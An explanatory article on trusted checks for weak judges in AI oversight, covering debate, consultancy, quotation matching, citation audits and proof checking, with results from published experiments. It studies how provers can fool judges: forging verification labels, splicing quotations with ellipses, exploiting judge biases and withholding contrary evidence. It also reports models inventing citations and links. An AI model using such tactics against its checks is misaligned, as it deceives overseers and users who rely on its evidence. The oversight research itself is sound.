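# Trusted checks for weak judges: quotation matching, citation audits, code execution and proof checking in AI oversight

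## What a weak judge has to take on faith

Trusted checks are procedures that take little effort and settle part of an argument without relying on anyone involved in it. Examples include matching a quotation against its source document, running a program to see what it prints, and replaying a formal proof in proof-checking software. AI safety researchers study such checks as part of scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on questions they could not have answered themselves.

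The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether to accept a system's answer. A *weak judge* has less information or less ability than the system and cannot redo its work. This situation is becoming common. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which AI agents search for proofs and human experts or tools check the result. These tools include Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, and Dafny, which checks that code meets its specification.

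Researchers often use two arrangements for questioning the stronger system. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and each tries to expose the other's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and first tried it on images of handwritten digits. In *consultancy*, one system argues for one answer and the judge questions it, with no opponent to reply. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that everyday chatbot use has the same structure as consultancy, because one model makes its case to one user without an opponent.

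Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, calls the party that supplies an answer with a justification the *prover*, and the weaker party that accepts or rejects it the *verifier*. A *trusted check*, or *verification primitive*, is a procedure whose result the judge or verifier can rely on without trusting any party to the argument. It has to take little work, because a judge with the resources to redo the prover's work would not need the prover.

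### Missing information and missing ability

A person can have an *information gap*, such as not having read a story they would understand, or an *ability gap*, such as being unable to follow a proof even with every line in front of them.

Many debate experiments create an information gap, because hiding a document is easy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. The judge saw the question, two candidate answers and the arguments, but never the story. The paper lists its reliance on hidden information as a limitation, since future systems may also reason better than their supervisors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added mathematics, coding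 and logic tasks in which both sides see the same material but the debaters are more capable models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, likewise had a strong model without privileged access to the answer argue before laypeople and weaker models. Neither design reproduces the gap between a human and a superhuman system, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats simulating that gap as the core difficulty of such studies.

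Every true quotation narrows an information gap a little. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman noted that debaters who go on long enough will end up quoting the entire story, at which point the judge can read it and ignore the argument. Michael and colleagues deduct a little from the judge's score for each extra round, partly for this reason. Quotations don't narrow an ability gap in the same way, since more pages of a proof are no use to someone who could not follow the first page. A check can help with an ability gap only if it does some of the reasoning for the judge or breaks the reasoning into steps the judge can manage.

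Ability gaps also vary in size. The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) assume a verifier who has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it. The paper leaves to future work the case of a supervisor who does not know how the task is done and so lacks even the description.

### One quotation, five assumptions

In an invented story in the format that Khan and colleagues used, a freighter captain named Orrin turns the ship around halfway to a distant colony. A judge who has not read the story has to decide why. One answer is that the fuel would not last, and the other is that Orrin wants to fetch a brother left behind at the port. The AI system argues for the first answer and offers one quotation: "We have fuel for nine days, and the crossing takes twelve." To get from that quotation to the answer, the judge has to assume five things.

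*The evidence is authentic.* The quoted sentence has to occur in the story. The quotation tool in these experiments checks this by searching the text for the exact string. Khan and colleagues observe that without verified evidence, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

The judge has to assume that the source is reliable. Orrin speaks the line to a nervous crew and may be lying. The text of a story settles what happens in it, but a character's words do not. Outside fiction, even the text can be wrong, as when a newspaper misreports an event or a scientific paper makes a mistake. Work on citations often sets this question aside deliberately. The guidelines in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) have raters judge only whether an answer represents its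 source accurately, and leave the source's trustworthiness to a separate task.

*The evidence supports the conclusion.* Even if the fuel really is short, Orrin may not have turned back because of it, since the ship might have been able to refuel on the way. The judge has to reason about this step, so an ability gap starts to matter even in a task built around missing information. When asked what happens if both debaters are confidently wrong, Bowman answered that the judge must confirm that the evidence comes from where the debaters say it does and, separately, that the arguments are logically sound.

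The judge has to take on faith that no decisive passage has been left out. Another part of the story might change what a quotation means, but the judge won't see it unless someone quotes it. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the stories averaged 27,700 characters and each of the two debaters could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so one round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. After five rounds, the judge would still not have seen over 90% of it. A debate opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage, but in consultancy, where there is no opponent, the judge has to think of asking for it.

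The judge has to trust that the quotation addresses the question asked. Suppose Orrin turns the ship around twice, and the question is about the second time. The quotation could be genuine, truthful and a full explanation of the first turn, with nothing relevant to that turn left out, and the answer would still be wrong.

String matching checks only the first assumption, so the judge must still take the other four on faith. In this story, the fuel answer is false, but the sentence quoted to support it always passes the check.

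### Error rates, soundness and completeness

A check or a judge can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

false acceptance rate = Pr(accept | the answer is wrong)

false rejection rate = Pr(reject | the answer is right)

A check's false acceptance and false rejection rates are both conditional on whether the answer is correct. A user usually wants to know the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which also depends on how often the supplier of the answers is wrong. Suppose a check with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10% receives 1,000 answers. If half are wrong, it accepts 25 wrong answers and 450 right ones, so about one in nineteen accepted answers is wrong. If 900 are wrong, the same check accepts 45 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so a third of accepted answers are wrong. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues keep the error rates separate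 from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and state their guarantees conditional on whether the claim is true.

Even the false acceptance rate leaves something open, namely which wrong answers went into it. A rate measured on a sample of ordinary mistakes is an average over those mistakes. The theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover and a verifier exchange messages, replaces the average with a worst case. In the form that Shu and colleagues give, with V for the verifier:

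soundness: for every prover and every false claim, Pr(V accepts) ≤ εₛ

completeness: some prover exists such that, for every true claim, Pr(V accepts) ≥ 1 − ε꜀

The two small numbers are the error levels. The standard definition only requires each to be at most one third, because repeating the exchange can reduce them. A sound verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does, and a complete verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest and capable prover. A verifier needs both properties, because it could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

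Surprisingly, a weak verifier can have both properties on a problem it cannot solve, as one of Shu and colleagues' examples shows. The verifier holds two networks of dots and lines, and the prover claims that they are not the same network drawn twice. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles the labels on its dots, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the two differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about the coin flip, so any prover has only a 50% chance of being right. Over twenty rounds, a prover making a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly every time.

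Completeness guarantees only that some prover could get a true claim accepted, not that the prover at hand will. A system can have the right answer and fail to justify it in a form that passes. A rejection therefore does not show that the claim is false. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines correctness and checkability as separate properties, so a model may be wrong on some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs on others.

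A check is sound only for a particular claim. An exact string match never wrongly accepts the claim "this sentence occurs in this text", whatever the prover does. But if a judge uses the same match to test the claim "Orrin turned back because of the fuel", it will accept that claim even when it is false, provided the prover quotes accurately.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over the benchmark's questions and doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct.

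A checker's average accuracy is especially misleading because the prover can choose what to submit. Suppose a checker catches 99% of the wrong arguments in a test set. If a prover can privately try 300 wordings of a wrong argument, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. If the checker has a systematic weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, a prover that finds it once can keep exploiting it.

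All of this can happen without a system that intends to deceive, because training that rewards answers for passing a check selects for whatever passes. Michael and colleagues point out that if human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings produces models that merely sound truthful. Carro and colleagues call the exploitation of a judge's biases *judge hacking*.

A language model acting as the checker is exposed to all of this, and calling it a verifier doesn't make it a trusted check. Amit and colleagues use "anchor of trust" for a verifier that is a simple, efficient algorithm, written by a person and proved to have a small soundness error. Nobody has a comparable proof for a general-purpose language model reading an argument. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a model verifying near the limits of its competence may reject valid arguments or miss the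 flaw in bad ones, so completeness and soundness can both fail. Zhang and colleagues would accept a model-based checker only with a bound on its chance of passing a false claim that holds for every prover strategy, which a high average score does not provide.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a trusted verifier that is itself a neural network. It is trained to give correct verdicts, while the prover is trained to persuade it. "Trusted" here refers to what the verifier is trained to do, and how reliably it does so has to be measured separately. Language models often serve as judges, but their verdicts are still opinions, which can be based on the results of trusted checks.

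### What each kind of check can settle

Four kinds of check come up repeatedly in this field. A quotation match searches a text for a string. In a citation audit, a person or model reads the cited source and decides whether it supports the claim. This is the least trusted of the four because the reader can make mistakes. Code execution runs a program and records the output. Proof checking passes a formal proof through a *kernel*, the small program inside a proof assistant that checks each step.

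The five assumptions carry over to code and proofs with some adjustment. For code, the evidence is the output, and the program and its tests are the source that has to be reliable. For a formal proof, the source is only the kernel and the axioms, and omission is not a concern in the usual sense, because no further fact can overturn a theorem that follows from its axioms. The last column of the table contains no successes because every check begins only after somebody has turned the question into a string, a claim, a test or a formal statement. As Zhang and colleagues note, checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original claim.

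| Check | Authentic | Source reliable | Supports the conclusion | Nothing decisive omitted | Matches the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation match | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Citation audit | Yes, if the auditor opens the source | No | Largely, as far as the reader is reliable | Only within the source read | No |
| Code execution | Yes, if the judge's side runs it | No | Only for the inputs run | No | No |
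| Proof checking | Yes | Yes, given the kernel and axioms | Yes | Yes, for the stated theorem | No |

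## Checking that a quotation is real

A program can check a quotation against its source in a fraction of a second, without understanding the question under debate. In the debate experiments that use such a check, the procedure has five steps:

1. The experimenters give the debaters a source text that the judge can't see, and keep their own copy of it.
2. Each debater writes an argument and puts markers around the words it quotes.
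3. A program searches the experimenters' copy for each marked passage.
4. The program replaces the debater's markers with new ones that label the passage as verified or unverified.
5. The judge reads the labelled arguments under an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

The program has to search the experimenters' copy of the text, because a match against a copy supplied by the debater wouldn't show that the quotation is real. Debaters see the labels on each other's earlier arguments, so they can attack an opponent whose quotation failed the check. The program checks only text inside the special markers, and the judge is told to treat words in ordinary quotation marks as unverified.

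Ansh Radhakrishnan used this tool with language models in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote an argument for each of two answers without seeing the opposing argument, and a judge model chose between the answers. As Radhakrishnan trained the two models together, the judge's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the question and the answers stayed at about 67%.

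In 2024 Khan and colleagues reused the markers and labels, and added human judges and several rounds of argument. Kenton and colleagues then adapted the tool to articles as well as stories, and had to change "quote" to "passage" in the instructions. When asked for a "quote", models looked for lines of dialogue and extracted nothing from articles without speakers.

### Deciding what counts as a match

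Debaters make copying mistakes, and the program in the Anthropic update used a "somewhat strict" pattern match that gave a harmless slip the same unverified label as an invented sentence. One of the published transcripts appears to contain an example. The debate is about whether a character named Dan took his companion Blote to a prison, which is the right answer, or to a time machine factory. The debater arguing for the prison quotes a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and their machine passes through a barred door. The passage very probably comes from the story, but the program labelled it unverified, while it verified every marked quotation on the factory side. A judge who followed the instructions strictly would have disregarded the best evidence for the right answer.

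Khan and colleagues convert the quotation and the story to lower case and remove punctuation before looking for an exact match. A quotation with a wrong comma or capital letter can therefore still pass, but so can some quotations whose meaning has changed. If a character asks "We're out of fuel?", a debater can quote the line as "We're out of fuel." and pass the check. A plain character search also finds "able to land the ship" inside "unable to land the ship" unless the program matches only whole words.

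Looser matching is riskier still. Suppose a program accepts any passage that keeps at least 90% of the words in the original sentence. The sentence "We do not have enough fuel to make the whole crossing" has eleven words. Dropping "not" leaves ten, or 91%, so the program accepts a quotation with the opposite meaning.

Similarity scores can still help to sort the failures. When Khan and colleagues counted fake quotations, they included only those that were longer than seven words and shared no short run of words with the story, which separates invented quotations from badly copied ones. A tool could also use a similarity score to find the passage a debater probably meant, then show the judge the source's own wording. This would allow for copying errors without making the judge rely on the debater's copy, and it would restore the missing question mark.

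A match on a very short quotation is weak evidence, because words like "no fuel" could appear in almost any story about a spaceship. The tool that Khan and colleagues describe has no minimum quotation length. An eight-word minimum would screen out such fragments, but it would also exclude a decisive reply like "I lied." Showing the judge the sentences on either side may be a better remedy. Radhakrishnan set no maximum on how much a debater could quote. The amount stayed roughly constant during training, and the Anthropic update says a sharp rise would have led to a penalty or a stricter limit.

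An exact rule rejects a quotation with words left out in the middle, so the debater has to mark two separate quotations. A program that allowed ellipses and checked each piece separately would be easy to fool. Suppose Orrin, the freighter captain in the earlier example, says, "I turned back because of my brother, and the crew can think what they like of the fuel." A debater could quote this as "I turned back because … of the fuel." Both pieces are genuine, in the right order and from the same sentence.

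The verified label is useful only if the program alone can issue it. Debaters write plain text and see the label in their instructions, so they could type it themselves. The tool that Khan and colleagues describe leaves text outside the debater's quotation markers unchanged, so a forged label could reach the judge unless some other part of the code removed it. One remedy is to delete every such label from a debater's output before the check runs. A safer design stores the labels separately from the text and displays them on the judge's screen. Khan's human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow, but colours help only if the software doesn't take them from labels that a debater can type.

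### Getting the judge to use the label

Khan and colleagues found that model judges given their first set of instructions believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers edited finished debates on 150 questions, changing the correct debater's quotations from verified to unverified in some copies and the incorrect debater's in others. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same either way.

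They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more fully and make the judge consider them while reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater had lost its verified labels and low when the correct debater had. The researchers still report that their model judges sometimes believe unverified quotations, which they list as a bias.

In the same experiment, the correct debater's quotations had all passed the check, and removing their labels was enough to lower accuracy. So once a judge relies on the labels, a matching rule that often rejects real quotations can cause wrong verdicts by itself.

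Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling the quotations in every draft before another model chose which draft to submit. In some versions, a critic model also told the debater to correct inexact quotations. A system could instead delete unverified passages before the judge sees them. The judge would no longer need to follow the instruction, but an honest debater who miscopied a line would lose it altogether.

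### The 2024 experiments with hidden stories

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds got right. Each question came with the right answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them.

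A debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, with up to 150 words each. A consultant had up to 300 words per round, so the AI side was limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy transcripts. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the system produced 16 drafts and submitted the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive.

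| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89%, from an earlier study |

Random guessing would score 50%. The human judges' debate and consultancy figures come from 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions, and their "no help" figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. The 89% probably understates the ceiling, because Khan and colleagues removed the questions that careful readers got wrong.

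One way to read the model's row is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and reading the story each protocol covers:

share recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

For debate this is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%. For consultancy it is about 13%.

Judges became more accurate as Khan and colleagues selected debaters more heavily for persuasiveness. Selecting consultants the same way made judges less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

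These figures are for models from around the start of 2024, which are now several generations old. They don't measure how well a current model would judge or mislead.

### How much the arguments add

Khan and colleagues also tested which part of the transcript helped the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, they ran debate and consultancy in three versions, where the AI side could only quote, could only argue, or could do both as usual. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone.

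The low score for arguments alone is unsurprising, because the judge then has no way to detect an invented story. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate, which is more surprising. This is probably because no program checks what a debater writes outside the quotation markers. In the story about Orrin, a debater might quote the line about nine days of fuel and add: "He is alone on the bridge when he says this, so he has no reason to lie." That claim affects whether the judge should trust Orrin's statement, but it is false, because he is talking to his crew. A judge without the story can't tell. Khan and colleagues concluded that any free text helped the side defending the wrong answer to persuade.

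The experiment doesn't show that arguments are useless, because many of its questions have a passage in the story that nearly gives the answer. Questions that need several steps of reasoning might turn out differently. A debater that may only quote can also spend its whole word allowance on quotations, so the judge may see more of the story. The three-way comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing more text from the harm done by misleading prose. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because human judges find a transcript with both arguments and quotations more natural to read.

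*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with human judges and no AI debaters. Professional writers argued for both answers and picked snippets of the story as evidence. The judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could consult the story. With snippets alone, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When they could also read the opening arguments, they got 72.8% right and 20.4% wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, so the arguments seem to have added nothing measurable.

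Extra rounds did little for model judges either. Khan and colleagues got their best accuracy with model judges after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, became clearly worse as debates went on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges can answer these questions from the opening statements, before either side has replied. They think verified quotations contribute more to accuracy on QuALITY than argument does, and that a quotation-checking tool may be unrealistic for the cases scalable oversight is meant to address. Khan and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect useful forms of debate in any field to rest on checkable evidence, with simulators or experimental data taking the place of quotations. The two groups disagree about whether questions beyond human ability will usually have evidence that a simple procedure can confirm.

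### Why judges still reached wrong verdicts

Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they based their decisions mainly on the quotations. Human judges still chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. For all 161 wrong verdicts, Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the relevant parts of the stories and recorded what had gone wrong. One verdict could have several causes.

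In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it didn't use a line from the story that settled the question or refuted the opponent. Some debaters repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead of giving new evidence. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the correct debater failed to respond properly to its opponent. In a partly overlapping 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. The judge missed or misread key evidence in 25%.

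Consultancy failed for a different reason. In 74% of the wrong verdicts, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have refuted it, a tactic that Michael and colleagues also observed. When a judge asks for contrary evidence and receives none, the judge has no good way to tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Judges went along with a consultant without any plausible evidence in only 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts.

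Very few of these errors concerned whether a quotation was real. An honest side's use of unverified quotations contributed to 3% of the wrong consultancy verdicts and none of the wrong debate verdicts. The check worked, and most of the remaining errors occurred because nobody showed the judge the relevant genuine passages. Debate reduces these errors only to the extent that the honest debater can find those passages. Khan and colleagues therefore considered the debaters' skill, more than the judges', to be the main limit on accuracy.

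### Results on other tasks and in later work

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to other kinds of question. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge and included the passage check. Five used text questions with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of differing strength acted as judges.

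Where the judge lacked the article, debate clearly beat unaided answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article worked better than any protocol, even for weak judges. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering unaided |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
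| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate made no significant difference on the task with images. It beat consultancy across the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In earlier trials by Khan and colleagues, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge and no hidden text, debate improved on the best single-model result in only one of ten sets of questions.

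A quotation tool has no easy counterpart on one logic task, and the judge's mistakes there suggest why. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and traced 11 of the wrong verdicts to logical errors by the judge. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge didn't use that information. The judge also had no program that could show it when a step of reasoning was invalid.

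Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a smaller model to win debates about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. They also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer and neither side sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's advantage in this setting seems to come from giving the judge the evidence for both answers, and less from rebuttal. Training still mattered, because judges became more accurate as debaters improved but showed no such trend with consultants.

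*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same arrangement and argues that a judge who can't see the story must decide solely on the quality of the arguments. That is hard to accept when the transcript includes verified quotations, because in Khan's three-way comparison the judge did better with the quotations alone.

More recent work has moved toward tasks where the judge can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage in the QuALITY experiments shrinks when the judge can read the passage. They infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking of answers.

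In their own experiments on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. For three of the five model pairings, adding the critic cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. It had no effect for the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence without checking it. As on QuALITY, later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. These comparisons all use debate to judge answers, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses it to train models.

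Carro and colleagues also used no hidden text. Their debaters argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. Model judges started much higher and had mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

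This pattern fits the idea that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. But these debaters had no common source to quote, so the judges had to weigh one assertion against another. They scored 57.6%, far below the 88% that human judges reached with verified quotations in 2024, though the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to checking quotations.

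## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

The debaters in the QuALITY experiments all quoted from a story that the experimenters held. Most AI systems that cite sources work differently. A *deep research agent*, for example, searches the web, reads many pages and writes a report in its own words, with links to the pages it used. A string search can't confirm a paraphrase, so somebody has to open the cited page and decide whether it supports the sentence. A citation audit does this for every claim in an answer, in five steps:

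1. Split the answer into single claims and note which citation belongs to each.
2. Confirm that each cited source exists.
3. Retrieve the source.
4. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
5. Decide whether the passage supports the claim.

Programs can check that a source exists, fetch it and match quotations, but a person or model has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. An audit's final figure therefore depends on that reader's error rates, even when the programs work correctly.

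### Splitting the answer and finding the source

Auditors have to choose what counts as one claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well models support clinical answers with quotations, and treated each sentence as one claim. One model's answer advised a pregnant patient to take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The attached quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. The sentence is only partially supported as a single claim, while an auditor who split it into four would record three supported claims and one unsupported claim.

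Auditors also need a rule for matching citations to claims. In the main results of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a citation covers only the nearest claim before it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. A model that puts its citations at the end of a paragraph therefore looks much worse under the narrower rule.

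A program can test whether a cited web page exists by requesting it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied this test to links from ten models and agents released in 2024 and 2025. When a link failed, the researchers looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% of all links were counted as invented. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

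A model can run the same test on its own links before it answers. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them replace bad links. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links because of timeouts, paywalls and websites that block automated visitors.

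Bibliography entries need a different test, because an entry for a real paper can give the wrong year or identifier. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), exact or lightly normalised matching settled 94.1% of the fields, and a language model judged the rest. On a sample of those remaining fields, the model agreed with a human 80.4% of the time. Some disagreements arose when an entry gave a preprint's identifier instead of the published paper's, and the human recognised the two as versions of the same work.

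Retrieving the source is mechanical too, but it often fails. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to download 396,670 cited pages and got 58.3% of them. Most of the failures were on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. It is better to report such citations separately, because dropping them limits the results to sources that are easy to fetch, and counting them as unsupported blames the AI system for paywalls and other blocks it doesn't control. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used the copies of pages in each research system's activity log instead of downloading the pages again. Those copies show what the system read, even if the page has since changed.

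When the answer includes a quotation, the string match from the previous section can find the passage. For a paraphrase, a model usually has to search the source. Hirsch and colleagues ask a model to copy every passage that might support the sentence, and a program then checks that each one occurs word for word in the text. This check catches invented passages, but not relevant ones that the model missed.

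The reader then compares the passage with the claim. In TREC 2024, a shared evaluation of systems that answer from retrieved documents, readers chose between full support, partial support and no support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking whether the sentence would still be accurate if it began with "according to the citation".

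### Two ways to count supported claims

An audit can report its result as a share of all the claims in an answer or as a share of the claims that have a citation:

share of all claims supported = claims whose cited source supports them / all claims

share of cited claims supported = claims whose cited source supports them / claims with a citation

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. Sixteen have a citation, 14 of the cited sources exist, and 11 of those support their claim. The sources therefore support 55% of all claims (11/20) and 69% of cited claims (11/16). Of the other nine claims, four have no citation, two cite a source that doesn't exist, and three cite a real source that doesn't support them. Dividing by the 14 existing sources would give 79%, but would leave out the two invented ones.

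A system can raise the share of its cited claims that are supported by leaving citations off the claims that are hardest to support. The share of all its claims that are supported can be much lower. In the clinical test, Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations fully supported 44.1% of the claims that had a genuine quotation, but only 24.9% of all its claims. A system can raise both figures by making fewer and safer claims, so neither measures whether an answer is complete.

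*Citation recall* usually means the share of all claims that are supported. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) requires full support for recall but accepts full or partial support for precision. If a claim has three citations, one that fully supports it and two that are irrelevant, the claim passes for recall, but two of its three citations fail for precision.

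### From WebGPT to atomic facts

OpenAI's WebGPT was an early language model that collected evidence for its own answers. It browsed the web through text commands, including one for quoting a passage. The software saved the passage as a reference only if it found that text on the current page (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). Human raters could then use the saved passages to judge an answer's accuracy without researching the question themselves.

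*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind model that attached a quotation to each answer. After a short period of training, the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. The researchers then made every quotation exact by restricting the model to text from the retrieved documents when it was quoting. Human raters still had to decide whether the quotation supported the answer. They judged the answer both plausible and supported for 80% of questions in a factual set and 67% in a set asking for explanations. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

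FActScore, a measure from 2023, reduced the unit of checking to the *atomic fact*, a short statement that contains one piece of information. It breaks a text into these facts and reports the share that a chosen reference source supports. Because the auditor picks the source, FActScore also works on text without citations.

### Why a supported claim can be false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true." For example, if a travel website says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, an answer that repeats this and quotes the website is fully supported but wrong.

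A source can also be out of date. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. The system relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although its search had also found newer evidence for 52%. Anyone who cited the old figure as current would pass an audit against the old page. A claim that fails an audit may also still be true, as the starting week in the aspirin example may be.

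GopherCite's raters were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. This makes sense for training a model to give correct answers, but it makes the ratings depend partly on what each rater knows. The 2021 guidelines on measuring attribution avoid this problem by having raters judge only whether the source supports the answer.

### What recent audits found

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran one of the most detailed recent audits. They gave 14 models 222 questions that another model had written from four medical guidelines. Each model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the quotations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they supported the claims. Results for six of the models were:

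| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Claims with full support after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

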